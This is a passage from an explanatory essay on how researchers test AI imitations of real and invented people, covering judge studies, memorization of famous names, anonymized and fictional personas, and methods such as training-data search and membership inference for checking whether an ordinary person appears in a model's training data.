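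Participants did, however, rate a real answer as less authentic when the researchers attributed it to a randomly chosen panellist than when it appeared under the right name (r = 0.39). But this part of the experiment also showed them a short biography of the supposed speaker, so a participant could reject a Labour argument attributed to a Conservative minister without knowing how the minister talks.

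The experiment doesn't show whether knowing the speaker helped participants judge the answers. Among those who said they were at least somewhat familiar with the speaker, neither the gap between real answers and imitations nor the gap between right and wrong speakers was still statistically significant. Both sets of ratings were similar to those in the full sample, so the group was probably too small for the differences to reach significance.

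In a stricter test of believability, participants would be told that some of the answers are fake, and they would compare either two prepared statements or two transcripts of someone thinking aloud, rather than one of each. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and a current one could probably produce the hesitations too.

### What better-informed judges notice

An experiment on the philosopher Daniel Dennett is smaller and older, but it gives better evidence on what judges need to know. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's works. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett himself and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best. Judges tried to find Dennett's answer among the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

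Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time, but the researchers had expected 80%. If the experts either recognised his answer or guessed at random, with a 20% chance of being right, they recognised it about 39% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.20 ≈ 0.51). On two of the ten questions, at least one of the machine's answers got more votes than Dennett's own.

The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, but 98 ordinary research participants did little better than chance. The ordinary participants had a slightly different task, because they had to find the answer by an "actual human philosopher" rather than by Dennett in particular. Still, people who read philosophy often recognised the same machine answers that ordinary participants could barely tell from a philosopher's. A pass rate therefore means little unless the researchers describe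 the judges.

Specialist knowledge of Dennett seems to have helped little beyond a general familiarity with philosophy, although many of the blog readers had presumably read some Dennett. The experts also knew him largely through the kind of published work the model had been trained on. They could judge whether an answer sounded like the author of those books, which is different from what a friend could judge.

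Readers of fiction show a similar split, and fine-tuning can reverse the experts' judgment. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 readers with the same kind of training and 516 college-educated general readers compared unlabeled pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and chose the one closer to the author's style.

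When the models were given only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages and the general readers had no clear preference. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors, the trained readers chose the AI passage about 74% of the time and the general readers about 80%.

The published odds ratios make these preferences look more extreme than they are. The ratio for trained readers after fine-tuning is 8.16, which sounds like eight choices to one. It divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, those odds are reciprocals, so if p is the share of choices that went to the AI passage,

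odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

A 74% share for the AI passages gives a ratio of about 8.1, even though they won by less than three to one. By the same conversion, the ratio of 0.16 before fine-tuning means the trained readers chose the AI passage about 29% of the time.

The fine-tuned models beat human imitators, not the authors themselves, so these results don't show that anyone would mistake the passages for Atwood's own work. The models learned to imitate Han Kang, Yoko Ogawa, Annie Ernaux and Haruki Murakami from English translations, so the voice they learned was partly the translator's. The general readers also agreed with one another very little. But the trained readers agreed moderately well, and a detection program that had flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes the same reversal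 among expert readers. Experts who can spot a prompted imitation may therefore miss a fine-tuned one, at least over a page or so of prose.

### Matching the record

In the *Question Time* experiment, how authentic an imitation seemed was also almost unrelated to whether its content matched the real answer. Participants judged about half of the imitations to differ in content and only about a third to be similar.

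Herbold and colleagues then read 50 of the 255 pairs with differing content. In 13 of them, the model took a different position from the panellist, which suggests that this happened in about 13% of all 520 imitations. The range is wide, roughly 8% to 19%, because the sample was small, and the estimate assumes that there were no conflicts in the other 265 pairs. In another 14 of the 50 pairs, the model answered the question and the panellist did not, while the reverse happened only twice. Participants probably liked the direct answers, but dodging questions is part of how some politicians speak, so a faithful imitation would have to dodge the same ones.

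A panellist's answer on one evening is a narrow standard, since the same person might have answered differently a week later. It would be fairer to compare the imitation with everything the person had said on the subject by a given date. Those statements shouldn't be in the model's training data, a condition the *Question Time* episodes don't meet. They aired in 2020 and 2021, before GPT-4 Turbo's training ended, so its training data could include accounts of them.

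Some checks of this kind need no human judge. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates public meetings, holds back some of each speaker's real remarks and measures how well a model predicts them. The measure is perplexity. For N tokens it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the text before it)]

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means a closer fit to how the speaker talks. The same paper also trains a classifier for each speaker to separate that person's remarks from everyone else's, then counts how many imitations the classifier accepts. This is useful for comparing systems, but a classifier can learn a councillor's favourite topic as easily as her manner. If she mentions parking at every meeting, an imitation that always mentions parking will score well.

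The United States Supreme Court is an unusually good source for such tests because it publishes transcripts of nine people asking mostly unscripted questions. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave models the facts, legal question and argument so far from 62 cases from the first half of 2024, and asked them to produce a particular justice's next remark. Annotators then compared remarks in pairs and judged which was more realistic. Counting a tie as half a win, the best simulator won 55.6% of its comparisons, while the justices' real remarks won 41.1%.

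The researchers warn against concluding that the model outperformed the justices. Their simulators asked a pointed legal question nearly every time, whereas real justices also joke, talk to each other and deal with procedure. The annotators, none of whom had ever argued before an appellate court, evidently found a probing question more judge-like than a real justice's remark about the schedule.

Comparing the simulated remarks with the transcripts as a whole showed faults that the win rates did not. The models used a much narrower range of question types than the justices and largely missed the humour. They also did badly when the researchers changed the lawyer's last remark to something outrageous that a real justice would be expected to react to. The best simulators objected to breaches of courtroom decorum less than 40% of the time. They objected less than 10% of the time when the lawyer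 baited a justice with political talking points or suddenly argued for the other side.

There was less evidence that the model had captured each justice individually. GPT-4o asked more neutral questions as Chief Justice Roberts than as Justice Alito, which fits earlier findings about the two men. But adding a description of each justice's philosophy and politics did not noticeably change how combative the questions were. A direct test would remove the names and ask experienced Supreme Court lawyers which justice was speaking.

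Comparing an imitation with a celebrity's public record doesn't test whether it resembles the person in private. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes museum role-plays, including a chatbot at the Dalí Museum in Florida that talks to visitors as Salvador Dalí. Dalí's interviews were performances, so an imitation that matched them perfectly might be nothing like him in private. Testing how well a model imitates the private person requires material that the person did not prepare for an audience, such as diaries, letters or candid recordings. Richard Nixon left both speeches and secret White House tapes. A model trained only on the speeches could be tested on the tapes, but today's commercial models have almost certainly been trained on transcripts of the tapes.

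### Predicting something new

Politicians' votes are public and easier to score than their speeches. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had models vote as 710 members of the parliament on 47 proposals from 2024. They chose Llama 3.1 because its training data ended before the first of those votes. Its prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. It also included speeches about the proposal from each group's representative, with names and parties removed.

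About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so always predicting "for" would look accurate. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which for each option combines precision P (how many of the predicted votes were right) and recall R (how many of the real votes the model found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best result was 0.793, averaged over the three options and weighted by how common each was. Always predicting "for" would score 0.666. The model almost never predicted an abstention. It did best on the centre-left and liberal groups and worst on those at either end of the political spectrum.

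These are real predictions, but mostly of how parties vote. National party was the most useful item in the prompt, and a summary of the member's Wikipedia page worked slightly worse than the short list of attributes. In a test without step-by-step reasoning, the researchers replaced the speeches with ones arguing the opposite side, and the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. Someone who knows only that a member is a Green can predict many of that member's votes. Members' individual judgement would show most clearly in votes where they broke with their national party, so those votes should be scored separately.

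The same reasoning applies to predicting what a public figure will say. Researchers could record a model's answers and compare them with statements the person makes later. They would have to freeze any documents the model can look up, because a Wikipedia page edited after the event could contain the answer. They should also supply the news up to the day before each statement. Otherwise, the model might be wrong only because it lacked news of the war or resignation the person was responding to.

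The imitation should then have to be more accurate than two simple baselines, one that repeats the person's last known position and one that gives the party's current line. Both will often be right, so the informative cases are those where a politician reverses a position or departs from the party. Any one politician may provide few such cases, so a convincing test would need many politicians or a long wait.

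Imitations of dead people can't be tested against new statements. Dennett died in 2024, for example, so nobody can ask him ten more questions. Newly published letters could be used instead, if they weren't in the model's training data. Another option is to use a model trained only on text written up to a chosen date. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting modern models with examples of period prose worked poorly. It also discusses GPT-1914, a small model trained from scratch on books published between 1880 and 1914, so its training data contains nothing about later events.

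Such a model could be asked what Bertrand Russell would say about the First World War, and its answers could be checked against his wartime writings. GPT-1914 is probably too weak to do this well, since it is in the same class as GPT-2, a model from 2019. More recent work tends to imitate types of writer instead of individuals. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for historical imitation, asks models to answer as characters such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s" and deliberately avoids named people.

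## How much of a good imitation is recall of a famous name?

A model's training data usually includes a lot about any famous target. A high score for playing Harry Potter may therefore reflect skill at using the profile in the prompt, recall of the books, or both. Only the skill with profiles carries over to an ordinary person such as Margaret Ellis at number 14, who appears in no model's training data.

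According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce the whole of the first Harry Potter novel. Recall varies widely between books and between models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how much of 200 books researchers could extract from 14 models. They could extract 32% of *Things Fall Apart* from Llama 3.1 70B, but under 1% from a DeepSeek model of about the same size. A model that can't recite a novel may still know its plot and characters.

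The obvious experiment is to run the same test with and without the target's name:

contribution of the name = score with name and profile − score with profile alone

Memory can be enough for a good imitation even when removing the name barely lowers the score. Suppose a model scores 80 with both the name and the profile, 78 with only the profile and 75 with only the name. Removing the name lowers the score by only two points because the profile supplies mostly the same facts as the model's memory, which is enough to score 75 on its own. The 78 is the relevant score for predicting how the model would do with an ordinary person, provided that the model really can't tell whom the profile describes.

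### Taking away the name

Peng and Chen ran this experiment on existing benchmarks. They replaced the target's name throughout the prompt with a tag meaning "anonymous character", so the model read, for example, about the anonymous character's friends Ron and Hermione. Before scoring, they restored the name in the replies so that the tag could not affect the scores. On CharacterEval, which rates replies from 1 to 5, they averaged five ratings of consistency with the character, three for knowledge and two for behaviour and speech.

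| Model | With name | With placeholder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |

Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. That drop was about a quarter of the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini, and the three models stayed in the same order.

Scores fell in 31 of 36 comparisons, one for each of the three models on each of CharacterEval's 12 ratings. That points to a real effect, although the ratings overlap too much for the 31 falls to count as separate pieces of evidence. Five of the falls were significant, all for GPT-4o.

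Without the name, GPT-4o's rating for behaviour fell by 0.23, which accounts for half of the drop in its average. Its knowledge ratings fell by only about 0.05 each, and none of those falls was significant. They should have fallen most if the name mainly helped GPT-4o to recall the story. Losing the name seems to have affected how readily GPT-4o acted the part more than how well it recalled the facts.

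The second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, uses characters from Chinese and English scripts. GPT-4o-mini compared the replies in pairs, and a reply won only if the judge preferred it in both orders. Replies written with the character's name won more often than replies written without it. This is more consistent evidence that the name matters, but a win rate doesn't show how much better the winning replies were. The judge's instructions also favoured a more distinctive speaking style and richer memories of the character's life. A model told it is playing Draco Malfoy can supply both, and may exaggerate them.

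Peng and Chen found that removing a character's name usually lowers scores a little, and on CharacterEval the loss was significant for one model out of three. These results are weaker than their conclusion that anonymization "significantly reduces model performance", and they don't show that earlier benchmarks mostly measured memory.

They also don't show that memory is unimportant, because only the target character's own name was removed. In one published example, Professor McGonagall asks the anonymous character about the first flying lesson. The reply mentions Longbottom's Remembrall and the roof, which her question does not, and calls Potter a "mudblood-loving Gryffindor". The profile or earlier dialogue may have supplied those details, but any model trained on the books could guess that the character is Malfoy. Peng and Chen acknowledge the problem. A simple check would be to ask the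 model who the anonymous character is and report separate scores for the characters it fails to name.

They also tried to make up for the missing name by describing the character's personality. The model took a 60-question personality test while playing the anonymous character, and they added its four-letter result to the prompt with an explanation of the letters. For the 43 CharacterEval characters with personality types on a fan website, this raised GPT-4o's consistency score from 2.801 to 2.975, more than removing the name had lowered it. Gemini's score rose by 0.028 and Llama's fell by 0.011.

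The model worked out the personality type from a profile it already had, so the type added no new facts about the character. Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain came from the behaviour rating, while its ratings for accurate knowledge and empathy fell. In the flying-lesson example, the named Malfoy scoffs before he speaks, the anonymous one has no stage directions, and the one with a personality type scoffs and crosses his arms. The personality type may just have prompted the model to act more theatrically. It would be easy to do the same for an ordinary person, but the added gestures would improve the imitation only if that person makes them.

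### Better disguises

In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) compared several ways of hiding a story's source. They gave three models 200 passages from 40 novels, films and television series and asked where each came from. In different versions, they replaced the characters' names with placeholders, names from the same culture or names from a different culture. Names from a different culture, such as Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang for Sheldon and Amy, hid the source best. Placeholders like Peng and Chen's therefore hide the source relatively poorly, even when they replace every character's name.

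Replacing all the names lowered the models' accuracy on six tests of understanding characters by up to 45.2%. People's accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, so the questions were still answerable. The largest drop is a poor guide to role-play, however, because some of these tests involve identifying who is speaking in a scene from a well-known show, which is already close to a memory test. *Speak, Memory* (2023), an earlier study, used a similar task to find out which books a model had read. The model had to fill in a missing name in a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that contained no other names, which is nearly impossible for anyone who doesn't know the book.

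Newer models still depend on names to some extent. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) used 508 multiple-choice questions to test whether models detect mock politeness in fictional scenes. Renaming the characters, while keeping their ranks, relationships and dialogue, lowered the accuracy of four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, by an average of 3.5 to 9.7 points. A fifth model, which the researchers had trained for the task, kept its accuracy, so the dependence isn't inevitable.

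Some of these losses may be unrelated to recall of a story. *MemoReason* (2026) changed only the names in factual documents, and one small model's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 54.5% on questions whose correct answers stayed the same. The model may have been unable to use what it had learned about the real names, or the unfamiliar names may have made the text harder to process. A test of role-play could separate these explanations by also renaming characters absent from the model's training data. Any loss on those characters would come from the renaming itself.

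### Known characters against unknown ones

Another approach is to keep the names and compare famous characters with invented ones. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, did this with 109 famous characters and 102 new ones. Every profile had the same 28 fields, including goals, dislikes and behaviour in a conflict. For the famous characters, a model summarised fan-written web pages. For the new ones, the researchers combined attributes such as age and occupation at random and discarded implausible combinations. One model then wrote stories about these characters, and another summarised the stories. The profiles were similar in length, averaging 622 words for the famous characters and 551 for the new ones.

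Five open models played both the known and the unknown characters. On PersonaGym, where a character answers one question at a time and each answer is scored from 1 to 5, the average scores for the two sets never differed by more than 0.07. In the multi-character scenes of CoSER, all five models scored higher with the unknown characters, by 1.7 to 4.5 points out of 100. Only the largest difference, DeepSeek-V3.2's, was significant. Its size is uncertain because the paper's main results give 38.1 for known characters and 42.6 for unknown ones, but its breakdown by metric averages 39.1 and 41.6. Human raters also found little difference, between 0.04 and 0.11 on a five-point scale, and neither set always scored higher.

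The tests were sensitive enough to detect larger differences than these. In the same study, CoSER scores were 5.9 to 9.2 points lower when at least two of a scene's three characters were immoral.

Jun and his co-authors also paired each known character with the most similar unknown one and swapped their names, ages, genders, origins and appearances. On PersonaGym, Qwen3-235B's score fell by 0.17 for the known characters and 0.18 for the unknown ones. If a famous name helped much, the swap should have lowered one group's score more than the other's. The nearly equal drops seem more likely to come from profiles whose details no longer quite match.

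This result is compatible with Peng and Chen's, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies measured different things. Peng and Chen compared replies with and without the name for the same character, whereas Jun and colleagues compared different characters, and the invented ones may be easier to play. Jun and colleagues' scoring also left little room for memory to improve a score. A model wrote new scenes for all the characters, so there was no original dialogue to match, and the judge assessed fidelity against the profile. If a model remembered a true fact about Moriarty that was missing from his profile, using it would not raise the fidelity score.

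Recalling a famous character may even make the imitation worse. When Jun and colleagues varied the length of the CoSER conversations from 6 to 24 turns, scores for known characters fell as the conversations grew longer, while scores for unknown characters stayed steady or improved.

The result is encouraging for imitations of ordinary people, but Jun and his co-authors limit it to cases where the model has a rich profile. Familiarity may matter more when the profile is thin, because a model can fill the gaps from memory for Professor McGonagall but not for Margaret Ellis.

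### People whom no model has read about

The surest way to rule out the model's memory of a person is to invent the person. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2025) created 11 such people for *Human Simulacra*, including Sara Ochoa, a 44-year-old metal worker from a poor family. They chose the 11 from 100 candidate profiles and had GPT-3.5 expand each chosen profile into a life story over at least 50 rounds, with human reviewers checking the text after every round. The stories average nearly 12,000 words and total about 129,000.

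The researchers then wrote a questionnaire about each life and gave it to 14 models, first without any information about the character. The models scored between 8 and 24 out of 100. Every model scored zero on the fill-in-the-blank questions, so all their points came from multiple-choice questions, where they could guess. GPT-4-Turbo scored 12.0 without information, 78.7 with a profile and short biography, and 88.0 with a more elaborate system that retrieved memories and analysed them before replying. Since the characters were new, the whole improvement must have come from the supplied text. Tests with famous characters would benefit from the same baseline, because a model that scores well on Harry Potter's life without a profile is recalling what it learned in training.

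Knowing Sara's life story is easier than behaving like her, so Xie and his co-authors put GPT-4-Turbo's characters into 55 everyday situations, such as meeting a friend who wants to bring strangers. Human judges read the life story and wrote what they would do in the character's place, and other judges compared these answers with the model's. They also checked whether the personality in the replies matched the story. The elaborate system scored 77.5 out of 100, against 69.0 for a plain prompt and 65.5 for simple retrieval.

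These scores measure agreement with readers of a story. Readers may be wrong about a real person, who can turn down the invitation for a reason that isn't in any biography. Sara Ochoa exists only in the story, so they can't be wrong about her in this way.

Invented characters may also be simpler than people. Xie and colleagues repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant judges the length of a line after everyone else has given the same wrong answer. The strong-willed characters always resisted and the compliant ones always gave in. Real people are less predictable, and some resist for a while before giving in. According to one character's profile, she often withheld her opinions to avoid upsetting others, so the model had little to infer about what she would do.

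Using a model to help write the characters creates a further problem, because it may produce characters that are easy for models to play. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that descriptions became more positive and more subjective as models added more detail. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that model-generated populations were disproportionately young, educated, white, Western and politically progressive. Human reviewers can correct some of this, as Xie and his co-authors tried to do. Researchers don't yet know how much easier such characters are to play. They could investigate this by having models play the same real people from two profiles, one written by a friend and one by a model.

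*PersonaArena* avoids part of the problem by basing its 1,000 personas on real people, using a public collection of blog posts. A model inferred each blogger's occupation, personality, values and experiences from the posts, and replaced names and other private details. One persona is Kendall Williams, a 23-year-old dancer who is agonising over whether to cut her long hair. The model under test plays her in a newly written scene at a barbershop, and other models judge the performance. They work from the inferred profile, without input from the real blogger, who could say whether the imitation was good.

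The researchers also ran 50 personas with and without the anonymization. Four models' average scores moved by 0.03 to 0.08 on a five-point scale, two up and two down. An unknown blogger's name should mean little to a model, so these shifts give a rough idea of how much scores can move when only such details change. GPT-4o's loss of 0.092 in Peng and Chen's experiment is barely larger, but their test had thousands of questions, so its averages should be steadier.

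These bloggers' posts are public and may well be in a model's training data. Changing the names doesn't rule out recall, because a distinctive story about a haircut could still be recognisable under the name Kendall Williams.

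## Can anyone check whether an ordinary person is in the training data?

Researchers who test how well models imitate ordinary people often assume that the training data contains nothing about those people. Ng and colleagues, for example, take this as given for their ten volunteers.

It matters whether an ordinary person is in the training data. Suppose a model playing Margaret Ellis mentions a childhood in Leeds. If a local history site once interviewed her, the model may be repeating the interview, in which case a test meant to exclude recall has failed to do so. If nobody has ever written about her, neither the model nor a model judging its answers has anything to check Leeds against. The judge may then mistake a fluent invention for knowledge because it fits the rest of the profile.

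Ordinary people can appear in training data too. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports substantial numbers of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text widely used for training. It is harder to establish whether the data includes a particular person.

### Searching the data

The most direct check is to search the training data, but outsiders can do this only if the developers have published it, as the Allen Institute for AI has for its OLMo models. The search engine infini-gram makes such searches fast. It sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so all occurrences of a phrase end up next to each other. It can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens.

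*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to find long, unusual stretches of a model's reply that appear word for word in its training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches 3.2 billion documents and takes about 4.5 seconds per reply. If a model playing Margaret repeated a sentence from something she had posted online, the tool could find the post, but it could not trace a fact the model had reworded. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the reply.

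Searching for a person is harder than searching for a phrase. Suppose Margaret Ellis wrote to her local paper under her maiden name, Margaret Doyle, and now posts on a gardening forum as "mossygate". A search for "Margaret Ellis" may return thousands of pages about other women. Adding her town removes most of them, along with any page about her that doesn't mention the town. Both searches miss her letters and forum posts, though the posts may be the best record of how she writes. She can supply the old surname and the username, but she may have forgotten an account from 2009 and may not know that her sister's blog calls her "Mags".

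A distinctive sentence from Margaret's own writing makes a better query, because a dozen words in the same order rarely recur by chance. But small edits can prevent an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code whose names had been changed. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens but poorly on passages of more than 15, because each changed name interrupted the match. A forum archive that replaced usernames could interrupt matches to Margaret's conversations in the same way.

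A match proves that a person's writing is in the training data, provided that she wrote the matching text, but finding no match is weaker evidence that her writing is absent, even when the whole collection is open. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) needed documents that were not in an OLMo model's training data. They searched 8.3 tebibytes of that data for shared passages of at least 40 words, and had to replace 156 documents that they had expected to be new. They concede that shorter or heavily reworded overlaps may remain. A search like this could miss many forum posts because they are shorter than 40 words.

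Nobody outside the company that trained a closed model can search its training data. An open web collection can stand in for that data, and this works quite well for well-known facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents relevant to thousands of trivia questions in five collections. When ranked by these counts, the questions fell in much the same order in each collection, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. But the questions were mostly about facts that appear between 100 and 100,000 times. A letter that appears on one web page could easily be in one collection and missing from another, and a company may also have licensed text that no public collection contains. Failing to find the letter in an open collection is very weak evidence that it wasn't in a closed model's training data.

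### What a few mentions leave behind

A model may be trained on text about an ordinary person and still produce nothing useful about them. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant training documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The questions with few relevant documents were not simply harder, since people who could read the background text did best on them.

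To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the model had already been getting most of those wrong.

A document counted as relevant only if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. For facts with fewer than five such documents, how often the subject's name appeared no longer predicted accuracy. Margaret's name might appear in 200 flower-show results without helping a model learn where she grew up.

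Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how recall depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the accuracy of each reference. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of weights in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the data. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation. A tenfold increase in weights raised the score by about 0.22 among the Llama models, while a tenfold increase in the literature raised it by about 0.08 across four model families. Topics aren't people, but if the same pattern holds for people, a larger model may remember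 someone whom its predecessor did not. A check on last year's model would then need repeating.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives one reason why models make up plausible details to fill gaps in their memory. When a fact is rare in the training data, predicting a common continuation is often safer. That would explain why a model inventing someone's childhood is more likely to set it in Leeds than in a village.

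*Anchored Decoding* (2026) grouped people by how often they are mentioned and found Llama 3.1 70B unreliable on biographies of people in the "rare" and "very rare" groups. Even the people in the "very rare" group have Wikipedia pages, so Margaret is probably mentioned much less often than they are.

### Asking the model about the name

Anyone can ask a chatbot what it knows about Margaret Ellis, but a single answer is hard to interpret. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) describes a tool that tests this more systematically. It gives a model unfinished sentences such as "Margaret Ellis lives in Le" and tells it to correct the last word. It uses up to five phrasings, each with the first two letters of the true answer and with 20 random pairs of letters. If the model keeps giving the same town whatever the letters, it strongly associates that town with the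 name. The tool also runs sentences about "this person" to find the model's default answers.

The researchers tried this on eight models with 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The models' answers were clearly more consistent for the famous people. They also had 303 residents of the European Union look up their own names in GPT-4o. The model was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of 50 features, and did best on sex or gender (94.4%), sexual orientation (82.9%) and native language (77.8%).

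A model can guess many personal details without having read anything about the person. A first name usually suggests a gender, and most people are heterosexual. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, report that accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their background, compared with 28.4% for the others. They point out that memory, inference and guessing from averages can all produce the same correct answer.

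They see a sign that GPT-4o did more than guess the most common answer, because it was often right even about less common traits such as blue eyes. But some prompts included the first two letters of the true answer, and "bl" leaves few eye colours to choose from. The comparison with "this person" may correct for some of that help, but perhaps not all.

A fact that is hard to guess makes a better test. The chance of guessing a full date of birth is below 1 in 35,000, so if a model produces Margaret's without any hints, the date was very probably in its training data. If the model gets the date wrong, the data may have included her without the model retaining the date, or it may not have included her. A refusal is no more informative, since the company may have set up the model not to discuss private people.

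When asked about Margaret Ellis, a model may describe a better-known person with the same name. Adding "from Stuttgart" to single out the right one may only prompt it to describe a typical resident of Stuttgart. Some models also gave confident answers about people who don't exist, such as that they were ambidextrous or that their phone number began with +1, so confidence alone is poor evidence that a model has read about someone.

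### Guessing from the model's confidence

Membership inference tries to work out whether a model trained on a particular text from the probabilities it gives the words. Training on a text makes its words more probable, so one might conclude that a model has read any text it finds unusually easy to predict. The trouble is that "Thank you for your email" is easy to predict for any model. Stronger methods therefore compare the model with a reference model that has not read the text:

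score = average log-probability per token under the model − the same average under the reference model

Researchers often measure success by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

Early tests made these methods look better than they were. They used old web pages as the texts a model had been trained on and recent pages as the texts it hadn't, so a method could score well by detecting changes in subject matter. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the two groups by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of 18 methods then had an average AUC of only 0.68, and school mathematics problems raised that average. Among the methods that needed no labelled examples, the one with the best overall average scored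 0.59 on ordinary pre-training data, which included web pages, academic papers and code.

More computing power doesn't solve the problem. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. For many texts the verdict was close to random, and could change if the model was trained on the same data in a different order. Of the 1,000 texts that looked most like training data, 713 really were. But a model can show signs of having been trained on a text and still almost never reproduce it. Recovering even the easiest of these texts from its opening would have taken more than 230,000 attempts.

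Banaei and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one from each pair, and inserted the chosen documents while repeating a late stage of an OLMo model's training. As a reference, they used the original model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents. An outsider would not normally have such a good reference.

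For new documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767. With one threshold for all types of text, set to wrongly flag only 1% of the other documents, the standard score caught 3.8% of the inserted ones. This catch rate is more useful than the AUC for judging a single text. If someone checked 100,000 texts, 200 of which were in the training data, the method would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 1,000.

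Repeated text is much easier to detect. The share of scientific papers detected rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight, although the last figures rest on only about 100 pairs each. Margaret's letter probably appears on one or two sites, compared with perhaps hundreds for a politician's speech.

Forum posts were a partial exception. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the method caught 52% of question-and-answer posts inserted once in the training data, compared with 5.5% of full scientific papers. This also depended on the nearly perfect reference model. Across all types of text, the share caught fell from 16.5% to 8.2% when the reference model had been trained on the original data in a different order, and to 2.8% when it was an earlier published version of the model.

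A person's writing is easier to test as a whole than piece by piece. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposed this for a writer who suspects that a company has trained on their books. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect the inserted collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A blogger might be able to assemble that many by pairing published posts with similar drafts that never left her computer.

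The drafts would have to be very similar to the posts. Training the model on many scientific papers also made papers the researchers had not inserted easier to predict, and this effect was larger than the effect of inserting a paper. When the researchers compared 13 of the papers left out of training with forum posts, the test wrongly indicated more than 99.9% of the time that the model had been trained on them. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of posts by other gardeners may predict Margaret's posts well even if it was never trained on hers.

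These methods also need the probabilities the model assigns to a text it didn't write, which chat services generally don't provide. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that even when those probabilities are available, the methods don't prove the model was trained on the text, because nobody knows how often they would give a false positive for that particular model. It makes exceptions for recovering the text itself from the model and for random strings or watermarks that the author planted beforehand, which Margaret is unlikely to have done.

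### Old collections and new texts

Some tests of ordinary people's writing use texts that have been public for years. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) uses blogs, news articles, Reddit posts and emails from the energy company Enron, all from collections that date from 2004 to 2017. The writers are mostly unknown, but models may have trained on their texts. The Pile, a public collection that developers have used to train several open models, includes the Enron emails. A bad result on such texts is still informative, because having trained on them should have helped the model, but a good result could be partly recall.

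Using texts written after the model's training ended avoids much of this problem. Researchers need the cutoff date for the exact model version and should turn off web search. They should also check that the new text doesn't repeat an old one, because people often reuse their stories. The model can't recall a blog post written after its training, but it may still have learned the blogger's voice from ten years of earlier posts. Testing how well a model can learn to imitate a person from a profile alone therefore requires someone with little earlier writing online.

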